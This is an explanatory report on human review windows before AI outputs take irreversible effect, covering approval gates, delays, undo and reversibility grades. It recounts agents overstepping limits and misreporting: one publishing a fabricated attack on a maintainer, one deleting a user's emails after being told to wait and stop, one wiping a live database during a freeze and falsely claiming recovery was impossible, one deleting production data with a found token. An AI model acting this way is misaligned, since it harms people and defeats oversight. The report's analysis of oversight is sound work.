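# Human review windows for irreversible AI outputs

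## What a review window is

A review window is the time between an AI system generating an output and that output having an irreversible effect, when a person could still stop or correct it. The output may be a published text, a message, an official decision, or an action an AI agent takes on a computer. An agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a mail account, a browser or a database. People design some windows, but others exist only because people are slow, and those close when a machine takes over the slow part.

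An email can illustrate the parts of a review window. Suppose a coffee wholesaler lets an agent answer its sales inbox, and a café chain asks what discount it would get on a larger order. The agent searches old correspondence and drafts a friendly reply offering 18 percent. The reply names a competing chain that already gets that rate, although the wholesaler had promised that chain to keep its terms confidential.

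| Time | Event | What the wholesaler can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent finishes the reply and clicks Send | Stop it or rewrite it |
| 14:00:00–14:00:30 | The mail service holds the message for thirty seconds | Stop it or rewrite it |
| 14:00:30 | The message leaves | Nothing that brings it back |
| 14:12 | The café chain's buyer reads it | Ask her to keep it to herself |
| 14:40 | She forwards it to her director, who rings the competitor | Warn the competitor, too late |
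| 16:15 | The wholesaler's sales manager finds it in the Sent folder | Apologise |

Release is the moment an output leaves the system that made it, whether it is published, sent, filed or executed. This email is released at 14:00:30, after a review window of thirty seconds, which the sales manager misses by more than two hours.

An output is irreversible if, after release, nobody can undo its effects or make them good with acceptable expense or effort. The email is irreversible because nobody can make the buyer forget a number. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that sorts agent actions by how reversible they are, puts content that an agent delivers to outsiders in its least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Deleting the message doesn't remove what the reader has learned. At 16:15 the sales manager can only compensate, which means taking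 a second action that offsets an effect without erasing it, such as sending a correction notice or a refund. She can apologise to the competitor and perhaps improve its terms.

An output can be released before its effect becomes irreversible. If an agent puts a wrong price on a web page at midnight and nobody visits before an editor takes it down at six, the window stayed open for six hours after release. By the same reasoning, the email's window ran until the buyer opened it at 14:12, but the extra time was of little use to the wholesaler, who had no access to her inbox and could not know when she would open the message. Waghmare and Sufi are stricter and count an effect as fully restorable only if no outsider has "seen, received or acted upon the changed state". For messages to outsiders, it is safest to treat release as the end of the window.

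A review window also has an expiry default, which determines what happens to a held output if nobody decides in time. The system can release it, discard it or pass it to someone else. In the wholesaler's case, the mail service released it. Whoever switched on the thirty-second delay chose that outcome, probably without thinking about unattended agents.

### Gate, delay and undo

Vendors and researchers use "human in the loop" or "user control" to describe several arrangements that work quite differently, and product names add to the confusion.

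An approval gate is a step at which an output waits until a person says yes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agent software involves its users, identifies approval at run time as the only category that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a human. In the simplest version, the person can only allow or deny the action. LangChain, a software library for building agents, also lets the person edit the action before approving it, so the sales manager could cut half a sentence and send the rest. OpenAI offers an approval gate for agents that a workplace sets up in ChatGPT. The user can require the agent to ask before it sends an email, edits a spreadsheet or adds a calendar event.

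Delayed release is a step at which an output waits for a set time and then goes out unless someone stops it. The most familiar example is Gmail's "Undo Send", a misleading name because the message has not yet been sent. Gmail displays "Message sent" beside an Undo link, but Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that Gmail waits before sending and that clicking Undo cancels the message during the wait. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* says the user can set this period to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns the university's Gmail users that they have no other way to recall an email once the period ends.

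Undo after release means trying to reverse an output that has already been sent, as Microsoft Outlook's Recall function does for email. SupportBee's *How to Unsend an Email in Gmail (and Extend the 30-Second Window)* describes Recall as limited to Microsoft's Exchange mail servers and unreliable even there, though this is a software vendor's blog post and weak evidence. Undo works better for outputs that stay internal, such as a private file with a saved copy. Even then, Waghmare and Sufi point out that restoring the old copy can erase work a colleague has added since.

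Confusing delay with undo leads to bad designs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide for developers, recommends letting harmless actions run, blocking dangerous ones until a person approves, and letting recoverable ones in between run while notifying the user, who can undo them. The guide puts sending an email in that middle tier, along with creating a draft and modifying a file. This looks like a mistake for an email to an outsider, because the sales manager would be notified promptly of something she could no longer change. The advice would make sense if "undo" meant cancelling a delayed message, as it does in Gmail, but then the agent would not yet have sent the email, and the designer would have to decide how long to hold it.

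The differences are clearest when the reviewer is away, for example when the sales manager is on a flight from 1:30 to 4:15.

With an approval gate, the draft waits in a queue while the reviewer is away. This prevents the leak, but it also delays replies to the café chain and to the other customers who wrote that afternoon, nearly all of whom would have received good replies. If the chain buys its coffee elsewhere by four o'clock, the wholesaler loses the sale.

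With delayed release, the email goes out at 14:00:30, just as it would if she had read and approved it. The Sent folder looks the same in both cases, so anyone who checks later sees a message that appears to have passed review. A three-hour delay would have given her time to land and stop the email, but replies would have been slow all afternoon.

With undo after release, the email leaves as soon as the agent clicks Send, without even a thirty-second delay. The buyer reads it, the buyer's director picks up the phone, and the harm grows while the sales manager is on her flight. When she lands, the undo command may still be on her screen, but it no longer does anything useful.

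The default action on expiry can turn one of these arrangements into another. Developers usually put a time limit on a gate so that a forgotten request does not block the agent indefinitely. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, sample code from a company whose software runs long computer processes, a request times out if nobody answers within five minutes, and the program carries out only approved actions. Sample code from Inngest, a company in a similar business, sends an unanswered request to a second person after four hours and gives that person another four. *human in the loop*, a personal developer guide by jagguvarma15, suggests denying high-risk requests on expiry and approving low-risk ones automatically. A gate that approves on expiry is in effect a delayed release, because the output goes out unless someone rejects it in time. Under that rule, if a designer had classed the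 wholesaler's routine sales replies as low risk, the leak would have gone out when the time limit expired.

### What has to happen inside the window

A delay does not prevent harm by itself. Those thirty seconds could protect the wholesaler only if someone looked at the email, noticed what was wrong with it and had the power to stop it.

The part of a review window that designers most easily take for granted is that someone will be looking. Gmail shows its Undo link at the bottom left of the screen where the sender has just clicked Send. That is a good place for a human sender, because people often remember a missing attachment a moment after they click. But if an agent clicks Send in a browser on its own remote computer, there may be nobody in front of that screen.

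A reviewer can look carefully at an output and still have no chance to notice what is wrong with it. The reply to the café chain is fluent and polite, and it answers the question. Its fault lies in a promise to a third party that the text doesn't mention. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), agents add this problem to the old ones with consent boxes and security warnings, because the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents damage users' files, gives the example of a prompt that asks for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

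Power to stop the output requires both authority and a working mechanism. An assistant at the wholesaler might spot the competitor's name but have no right to hold up the sales manager's correspondence, or no access to the account where the Undo link appears. A rejection must also keep the agent from producing the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, observes that agents by design look for another path after a user denies a request. If the sales manager rejects the email and the agent then posts the same sentence in the café chain's ordering portal, the disclosure happens anyway. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research by Wang on a related problem with approvals, "approval laundering", in which the software executes a different action from the one the user approved.

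### The terms for how well review works

Hold share is the fraction of harmful outputs that the system stops for review. If the wholesaler's gate covers only emails with attachments, the leaking reply goes out without review, no matter how vigilant the sales manager is.

The catch rate is the fraction of harmful or wrong outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects, counting only those that reach the reviewer. If ten leaking drafts reach the sales manager and she stops seven, her catch rate is 70 percent.

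In ordinary work, nobody would know there were ten leaks, because the emails with the leaks she missed look just like the others she approved. Testers get around this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material under review and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The sales manager might remember the promise of confidentiality, see the competitor's name, and assume the agent had checked.

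Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests, most of them harmless. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they grew less careful over time and clicked through prompts that looked familiar.

Automation bias can affect the first decision of the morning, whereas fatigue builds up over many decisions, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. Fatigue also makes it hard to decide how often to ask for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that with too many prompts people click approve by reflex, and with too few, irreversible damage gets through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises designers to consider dropping the gate for any type of action that users always approve. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline rather than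 growing trust. Repeated approval alone therefore doesn't show that users consent to removing the gate.

### Why the window has shrunk

Until recently, most AI systems that wrote text handed a draft to a person, who had to read it, or at least copy it into an email, and click Send. This gave her a review window, though nobody had designed one. It lasted as long as she liked, and the draft stayed unsent until she acted. TechRadar's *Should AI write your marketing emails?* contrasts a clumsy suggestion for a subject line, which is easy to ignore, with an agent that sends the wrong offer to the entire mailing list, which is a much bigger problem.

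The first agents that could act for a user still paused for that person's review before some actions. OpenAI trained Operator, a browser agent, to ask for confirmation before it placed an order or sent an email, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. For its later ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. Both arrangements depend on the user staying near the screen after assigning the task.

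That assumption is weaker for agents that run all the time. OpenAI launched its version, called dots, in September 2026, and in December OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. A dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), the user writes rules for which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may not take at all. Meta, xAI and Anthropic sell similar agents.

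These products still have gates. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot finds that a television has become cheaper since the user bought it and starts a refund request once the user approves. Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones* reports that the research a dot does on its own initiative is read-only, that an automatic check examines certain actions before they run, and that users must change passwords and move money between accounts themselves. But the default has changed. A draft stayed unreleased until a person acted, whereas an action that the user has cleared in advance for an always-on agent goes from generation to release with at most an automatic check in between.

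Inngest's sample code lists four tools that need human approval. They send email, delete a record, run a database command, and deploy software, which means putting a new version into live use. People used to do each of these steps by hand, and the time they took served as the review window. Now there is a window only if a developer has added the tool to the list. If a tool isn't listed, its output takes effect as soon as the computer runs the command, which is how AI outputs have come to take effect before anyone checked them.

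## AI outputs that took effect before anyone checked them

The wholesaler's email is hypothetical, but real AI outputs have taken effect before anyone checked them. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to study. One agent published an attack on a programmer, and another deleted hundreds of a user's emails. Two US federal judges issued rulings that contained invented material. A technology news site published quotations from a man who had never written them.

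The checks were missing or failed for different reasons. Nobody had set up a gate for the agent that published the attack. The owner of the inbox had asked her agent to wait for approval, but nothing enforced the request. Both judges' offices had a review process, but by the judges' account the drafts went out without it. No reviewer saw the output in these cases, so the weak point was the hold share. At the news site, people handled the text before publication but missed the false quotations, so the weak point there was the catch rate.

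### An agent that nobody supervised

On 10 February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer. Matplotlib requires a person who understands a change to take responsibility for it. Early the next day, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website and linked to it from the discussion of the rejected code. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of insecurity and prejudice, used personal information the agent had found online, and presented made-up details as fact.

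Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib, but it takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. Shambaugh declined the agent's change, so the library stayed the same. But the agent could publish its blog post to the website without anyone's approval.

Six days later, a person claiming to be the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reprinted, the operator described telling the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. The blog was meant to let the operator follow the agent's work without getting messages from it. When the agent sent a message about a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied reviewing the attack before it went online.

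The operator monitored the agent by reading what it had already published, so there was no review window. When the agent later reported that people were objecting to the post, the operator told it to act more professionally and kept it running.

Nobody else could easily step in. Shambaugh did not know whose agent it was, and The Register had received no reply from the email address on the agent's account at GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, when it published *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). GitHub told The Register that it holds the owner of an agent's account responsible for what the account does, but did not say whether the owner has to answer messages.

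The operator's story is hard to verify, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an agent. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target, but he lists evidence on each side. GitHub data he compiled show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. That looks like software rather than a person at a keyboard, though the operator could have messaged the agent at any point. If the operator approved the post, then a person checked it before publication, and the case is one of deliberate harassment rather than missing review.

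Chatbots were producing false statements about people well before this, but usually for one reader at a time. In 2023, an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, according to The Register. In a similar suit by an American radio host, OpenAI argued in part that it warns users that answers may be wrong. That defence relies on the user to check the answer, but an agent that publishes on its own has no user checking its output first.

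Shambaugh saw the post the same day and spent hours drafting a public reply. The agent also posted an apology that day. The Register later found that the attack was no longer on the website but was still readable in GitHub's version history. These corrections did not reach everyone who had read the attack. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. He also worries about software reading the attack, such as a chatbot that a future employer asks to assess his job application.

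He thinks his reply has contained the damage so far, and he credits his preparation. He had already recognised the author as an agent, knew how the software worked, and had time to write. Most targets would have fewer of these advantages.

### A gate made of words

Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had been working well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

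The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept issuing commands. The agent had labelled one of these commands a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep.

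Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and whatever the agent has read. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent software replaces older text with a shorter version. Yue's inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the shorter version left out the condition she had attached to the clean-up. The agent continued the clean-up without it.

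A real approval gate is built into the program that carries out the agent's commands, so it works regardless of what the model retains. Yue had only a request to the model, which could work only while the request remained in the context window. Her small inbox could not reveal this weakness because it never filled the window. Testing an instruction this way shows whether the model follows it, but not whether the software will preserve it.

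An agent can lose an instruction through editing as well as compaction. OpenClaw agents take their character and rules from a file called SOUL.md, which they may edit, so an agent could remove or change a rule that its user relies on to hold back risky actions. The version that MJ Rathbun's operator published prohibited being obnoxious or leaking private information and permitted everything else. It also included an instruction not to back down when the agent was right. The operator could not say when that instruction was added or whether the agent had written it.

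Yue had noticed the problem and had the authority to stop it, but she couldn't do so from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini the agent was working on. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she ended the deletions by killing all the processes on that machine. She probably lost some emails while she was typing and running, since each one was safe until the agent reached it.

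The figure of hundreds of lost emails comes from *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The OECD labels the description as AI-generated, so the number may be unreliable. It is also unclear whether the emails were permanently lost, since people can usually restore deleted mail from a trash folder for a while. The damage depends on whether a copy survives, as it does with the company databases that agents have deleted.

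### Rulings that skipped their review

In October 2025, two federal judges explained to the courts' administrative office how rulings with AI-generated errors were issued under their names. Both were responding to questions from Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, a lawyer for CorMedix sent him a list of mistakes in the opinion. Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research, which his policy prohibited.

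The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the errors in Judge Neals's opinion, which misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases. Neals cited one of them, *Dang v. Amarin*, as applying a doctrine that helps shareholders show what executives knew, but the court in that case rejected the shareholders' arguments under the doctrine and dismissed their complaint. The other two cases also went against the shareholders, so all three errors favored the shareholders' side. The opinion also contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and it attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made.

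On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that holds a situation in place until a court can consider it more fully. The order paused a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate (2025) acknowledged that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the order contained made-up text of state law and listed as litigants people who had no part in the case.

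Drafts in both judges' offices normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. The judges wrote, in nearly identical sentences, that in each case an early draft went onto the docket, the court's public file, without that review. In their letters, neither judge explained who filed the draft or how it got past the people who should have read it.

Some doubt remains about whether the review was skipped. A judge has reason to prefer saying that a review was skipped to admitting that it failed. If a clerk checked the draft and missed the errors, the office is poor at catching them, and nobody outside could tell from the ruling whether the review had failed or been skipped. Grassley (2025) cites a Reuters report from that summer in which an unnamed person gave the same explanation for Neals's opinion. But The Washington Times traces the disclosure about the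 intern to the judge's own office, so the report adds little independent support.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the CorMedix draft. Neals (2025) records in the corrected opinion that the defendants filed their last brief on the motion in August 2024, ten months before the draft went out.

Judge Neals has since put his ban on generative AI in writing and tightened his review. The written rule may not add much, because the intern had already broken an unwritten ban and the law school's own policy. Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach printouts of the cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to the final draft. A second reviewer doesn't help if a draft can still reach the docket without passing the first, but the printouts might help, because anyone about to file a draft without them can see that it isn't finished.

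Wingate's order suspending a Mississippi law contained invented legal text and was in effect for three days before his court replaced it. Neals withdrew his opinion the day after the lawyer's letter and issued the corrected version on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the case. He wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided any irreparable harm to the litigants or their lawyers. That seems right for the parties in his own case, since CorMedix had not asked him to reconsider and the result stayed the same. But lawyers in another shareholder suit had already cited the flawed opinion to support their case. After opposing lawyers pointed out errors, they said they would withdraw the citation, according to the ABA Journal.

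Grassley also objected to both judges' removal of the original rulings from public view. They had done this so that nobody would cite the rulings, but he wanted them back on the docket as a record of what had happened. Copies remain in the public files because lawyers had attached them to their own filings. Grassley also complained, wrongly, that the corrected CorMedix opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one. A footnote records that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but doesn't explain what was wrong with the draft.

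### Quotations nobody compared with their source

On 13 February 2026 Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran an article about the agent's attack on Shambaugh. It included quotations that appeared to come from his blog, but he had never written them, and nobody from the site had contacted him. According to Ars Technica's *Retraction* (2026), the article went up at 2:40 pm Eastern time and came down at 4:22 pm. The site later admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

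Shambaugh's blog blocks AI software from reading its pages. He guesses that someone asked a chatbot to fetch quotations from the post, and that it made up plausible ones when it could not open the page.

The article needed only a small check. Shambaugh's post was public, and anyone who searched it for one of the false quotations would have found nothing. But an invented quotation, like an invented reference in a journal article, looks the same on the page as a real one. One of the quotations had Shambaugh warning that inaccurate posts can become part of a lasting public record. He had expressed much the same worry in his own words, so even an editor who knew his views would have had no reason to question it. As with the wholesaler's email, a reader could find the error only by opening another document.

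Ars Technica took the article down within two hours, but the site stated in its retraction notice only that the story did not meet its standards. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and explain what had been wrong, because readers might otherwise doubt the attack itself. He wrote that some already did. A copy of Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* also remained on another party's website, where the retraction had no effect.

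### How long the errors stood

| Case | Generated | Released | Discovered | Corrected | Who could have stopped it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | 11 February 2026 | Same day, with no known pause | Same day, by Shambaugh | Apology the same day; post removed later | The agent's operator | Readers who saw only the attack; the text in GitHub's history |
| Yue's inbox | February 2026, in a running session | At once, command by command | By 6:00 pm, by Yue | Yue stopped the agent some time after 6:03 pm | Yue, but only at the Mac mini | Unclear, depending on what she could restore |
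| Neals's opinion | Date not given | 30 June 2025 | By 22 July, by the defendants' lawyer | Withdrawn 23 July; new opinion 19 August | The intern, or anyone who ran the usual review | A citation in another suit, until the lawyers there withdrew it |
| Wingate's order | Date not given | 20 July 2025 | By 23 July, by the defendants | Replaced 23 July | The law clerk, or anyone who ran the usual review | Three days' suspension of a state law under a faulty order |
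| Ars Technica's article | Time not given | 13 February 2026, 2:40 pm | Same afternoon | Removed 4:22 pm; admission later | The reporter, or an editor who looked up the quotations | Copies elsewhere; doubt about the true parts of the story |

Outsiders can't work out how long the review window was for the rulings and the article, because the generation times are missing. It was probably long enough, since a judge with no urgent deadline can hold a draft for another week and looking up a quotation takes minutes. The two agents' outputs, however, took effect before anyone had time to read them. A longer window would have made a difference only in those two cases, and only if the person reviewing the output had used it well.

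A review gate that held the deletions would almost certainly have saved Yue's mail, because she objected as soon as she saw what the agent was doing. The operator of MJ Rathbun had told the agent not to ask before acting and responded to the public outcry with one mild remark, so they might have approved the post without reading it, or because they read it and enjoyed it.

If the skipped review of the rulings had included looking up each quotation, a clerk would have found that some did not exist. Noticing that the outcomes given for the three earlier cases were wrong would have taken more work, because the cases were real and the clerk would have had to read how each one ended.

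Everyone known to have found one of these errors had something to lose. Shambaugh was defending his reputation, Yue was protecting her email, and the lawyers had clients who had been ruled against. Courts have an advantage here, because most rulings disappoint someone who has a lawyer. Readers have little reason to report an error in their favour, and a false statement about someone who never sees it may stand indefinitely.

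### What incident lists leave out

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. These lists can't be used to measure how well human review works, because they leave out the errors that review stopped.

The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections of such cases, covers the attack on Shambaugh in *Incident 1373* (2026). To get its own entry, an incident must already have been reported somewhere else, except for "variants", which are close repeats of a case the database already lists. People rarely have a reason to report an error that a reviewer catches before release, such as a competitor's name that the wholesaler's sales manager cuts from a draft email.

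Nobody can calculate a catch rate from a list of incidents, because the list omits the errors that reviewers stopped. Suppose one court's staff receive 200 drafts with AI errors and stop 198, while another court's staff receive two and miss both. The catch rates are 99 percent and zero, yet each court adds two incidents to the list. The list may also omit some misses because nobody ever noticed them. Measuring a catch rate requires a test with seeded errors.

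Which cases appear depends heavily on who had the time or authority to document them. The entry on Shambaugh collects six reports, four of which he wrote himself. When the ABA Journal called Neals's office in July 2025, a judicial assistant said the court could not comment. The full explanation came three months later, in response to a senator. Most people who receive a faulty decision have no such help finding out how it happened.

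Counting entries is also unreliable because the count depends on how the database's editors group events. The database groups variants under the first incident, but it gives Ars Technica's false quotations a separate number, even though that article was about the attack on Shambaugh. The editors have sensible reasons for such choices, but a rise in entries could reflect their grouping, or how much journalists care about AI that month, as easily as a change in how often review fails.

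In the matplotlib case, a gate did stop one error-prone output, the code change itself. Shambaugh and his colleagues had been dealing with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, and they later concluded that this one was too fragile to be worth merging. The public knows about the rejection only because the agent retaliated. If the agent had moved on to another project, this would have been one more closed request on GitHub, and no incident list would have recorded that the gate had worked.

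## Which outputs cannot be undone and which are held for review

Matplotlib's gate covered the agent's code change, which a maintainer could have removed with a single command, but not its blog post, which couldn't be undone once people had read it. When reviewers have time for only some of an agent's outputs, it makes sense to hold the ones that nobody can undo. Someone has to decide in advance which outputs those are, and that often depends on details the designer can't see.

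### Grades of reversibility

Recent papers on agents sort actions by how far someone can reverse them, and several trace this idea to databases. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. While a transaction runs, the database may lock the records involved, so a long job can prevent anyone else from changing them for hours. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, called a saga, and pairing each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

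Suppose a program books a flight and a hotel and then finds that no rental car is available. It cancels the hotel, then the flight. The traveller has no bookings, just as before, but the airline may have kept a fee.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this thinking to agents and sort actions into four classes.

| Grade | What puts things right | Examples from Zhai and colleagues |
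|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing needs putting right | Reading a file, fetching a web page |
| Exactly restorable | An opposite action that brings back the original state | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Open to compensation | A second action that leads to an acceptable state, at some cost | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing affordable | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

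Under the second grade, an action *a* is reversible if it has an exact inverse, another action *a*⁻¹ that returns the world to its state before *a*.

Waghmare and Sufi add a fifth grade, "hard to recover", just short of irreversible. It covers actions that take another person, an outside process or unlimited effort to put right, including changes to passwords and access rights. Their test for exact restoration is also stricter. In addition to the condition that no outsider has seen the change, it requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full and that the user can restore it without help.

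The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as open to compensation because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible. Each is right about some emails. If an agent gives a client the wrong time for a meeting, a prompt correction fixes nearly everything. If it reveals a competitor's discount, as in the wholesaler's case, a correction doesn't help the competitor and may even draw the buyer's attention to the number. Both messages use the same tool, so a designer who gives "send email" a single grade will misgrade some messages. The stricter grade is the safer default, but it means holding a lot of harmless mail.

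Zhai and colleagues also distinguish an agent's memory from its effects on the world. Software can always rewind the memory by deleting the latest part of the agent's record. An agent rewound to just before it sent an email has no record of sending it, but the recipient still has the email, and the agent may well send it again.

They also prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with what the user now wants, no method of planning can fully satisfy the user. The proof is a few lines long because the conclusion follows from the definitions, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to leave irreversible steps until as late in a job as possible. The wholesaler's agent could have done all its research and drafting while the sales manager was in the air, and waited until she landed to send anything.

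### When an undo stops working

The same command can fall into different grades of reversibility depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file is irreversible unless someone kept a copy from which it can be restored exactly. An email becomes harder to take back once the recipient opens it.

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose software that keeps the copies automatically. Their design is for a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and it would let users type requests in ordinary language. Whenever a command changes a file, NaSh saves the old version, so the user can restore it much later, even after running other commands. The old versions take up disk space, so the system may eventually discard the oldest, making those changes permanent.

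Replit, whose agent builds and runs apps, lets customers restore a live database to any second in the past seven days. Customers can shorten this period to as little as six hours or switch the feature off, and those on more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. Longer periods cost more because they use more storage. Seven days is enough only if someone notices the mistake in that time. Lawyers took three weeks to report the errors in Judge Neals's opinion, and a database mistake that took as long to find would come to light two weeks after the default period had ended.

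Undoing a change can also do damage. When a Replit customer restores a live database, the old data replaces whatever is there now. A shop that restores Monday's data on Wednesday loses Tuesday's orders. According to Replit's documentation, the customer can afterwards go further back but not forward again, and should check the chosen time before confirming. Restoring a database should therefore require approval, especially if an agent is doing it.

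Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's mistake after someone else has worked on the same material. In one test, an agent edited a paragraph of a text file and a second writer then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the file they tried. A procedure that compared the original with both sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this procedure left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

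The result was worse in their tests of Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is to step back by one commit. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the current version history and left the agent's in place. If the agent's commit had finished a merge of two lines of work, stepping back restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was under way.

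In a test database, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the new row. Anyone who checked the recovery by comparing the database with its original state would have concluded that it had worked perfectly.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on the user's software. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting. Closing a tab can therefore be harmless or destructive, depending on the browser and how the web page stores what people type.

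These tests were small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose them to check particular claims about recovery. The tests show that an undo can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

### Two deleted databases

In two well-known incidents, an agent deleted a company's live database and someone told the owner that the data was gone, but it was recovered.

The first happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports that he had already declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

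The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the project back to an earlier saved state because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, had listed database changes among the things a rollback covers, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to it.

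Lemkin's deletion was reversible from the start, but he could easily have given up. SaaStr writes that the false information nearly prevented the recovery. A user who has just lost data is likely to ask the agent what to do next, because it answers at once. But the agent that made the mistake is a poor source of advice, and the user should consult the provider's documentation or support staff first.

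Part of the problem was that Replit used one database for both testing and live data. It has since separated the two, and by default the agent works only on the test database. This makes a repeat less likely, but it also means the ordinary rollback no longer affects live data. To recover it, customers now have to use the time-limited restore or a daily backup.

The second case involved PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live database while working on a separate test version of the system. The agent was part of Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, adds in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups stored with the database were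 lost too.

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side of the story without naming the customer. The agent found a token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service.

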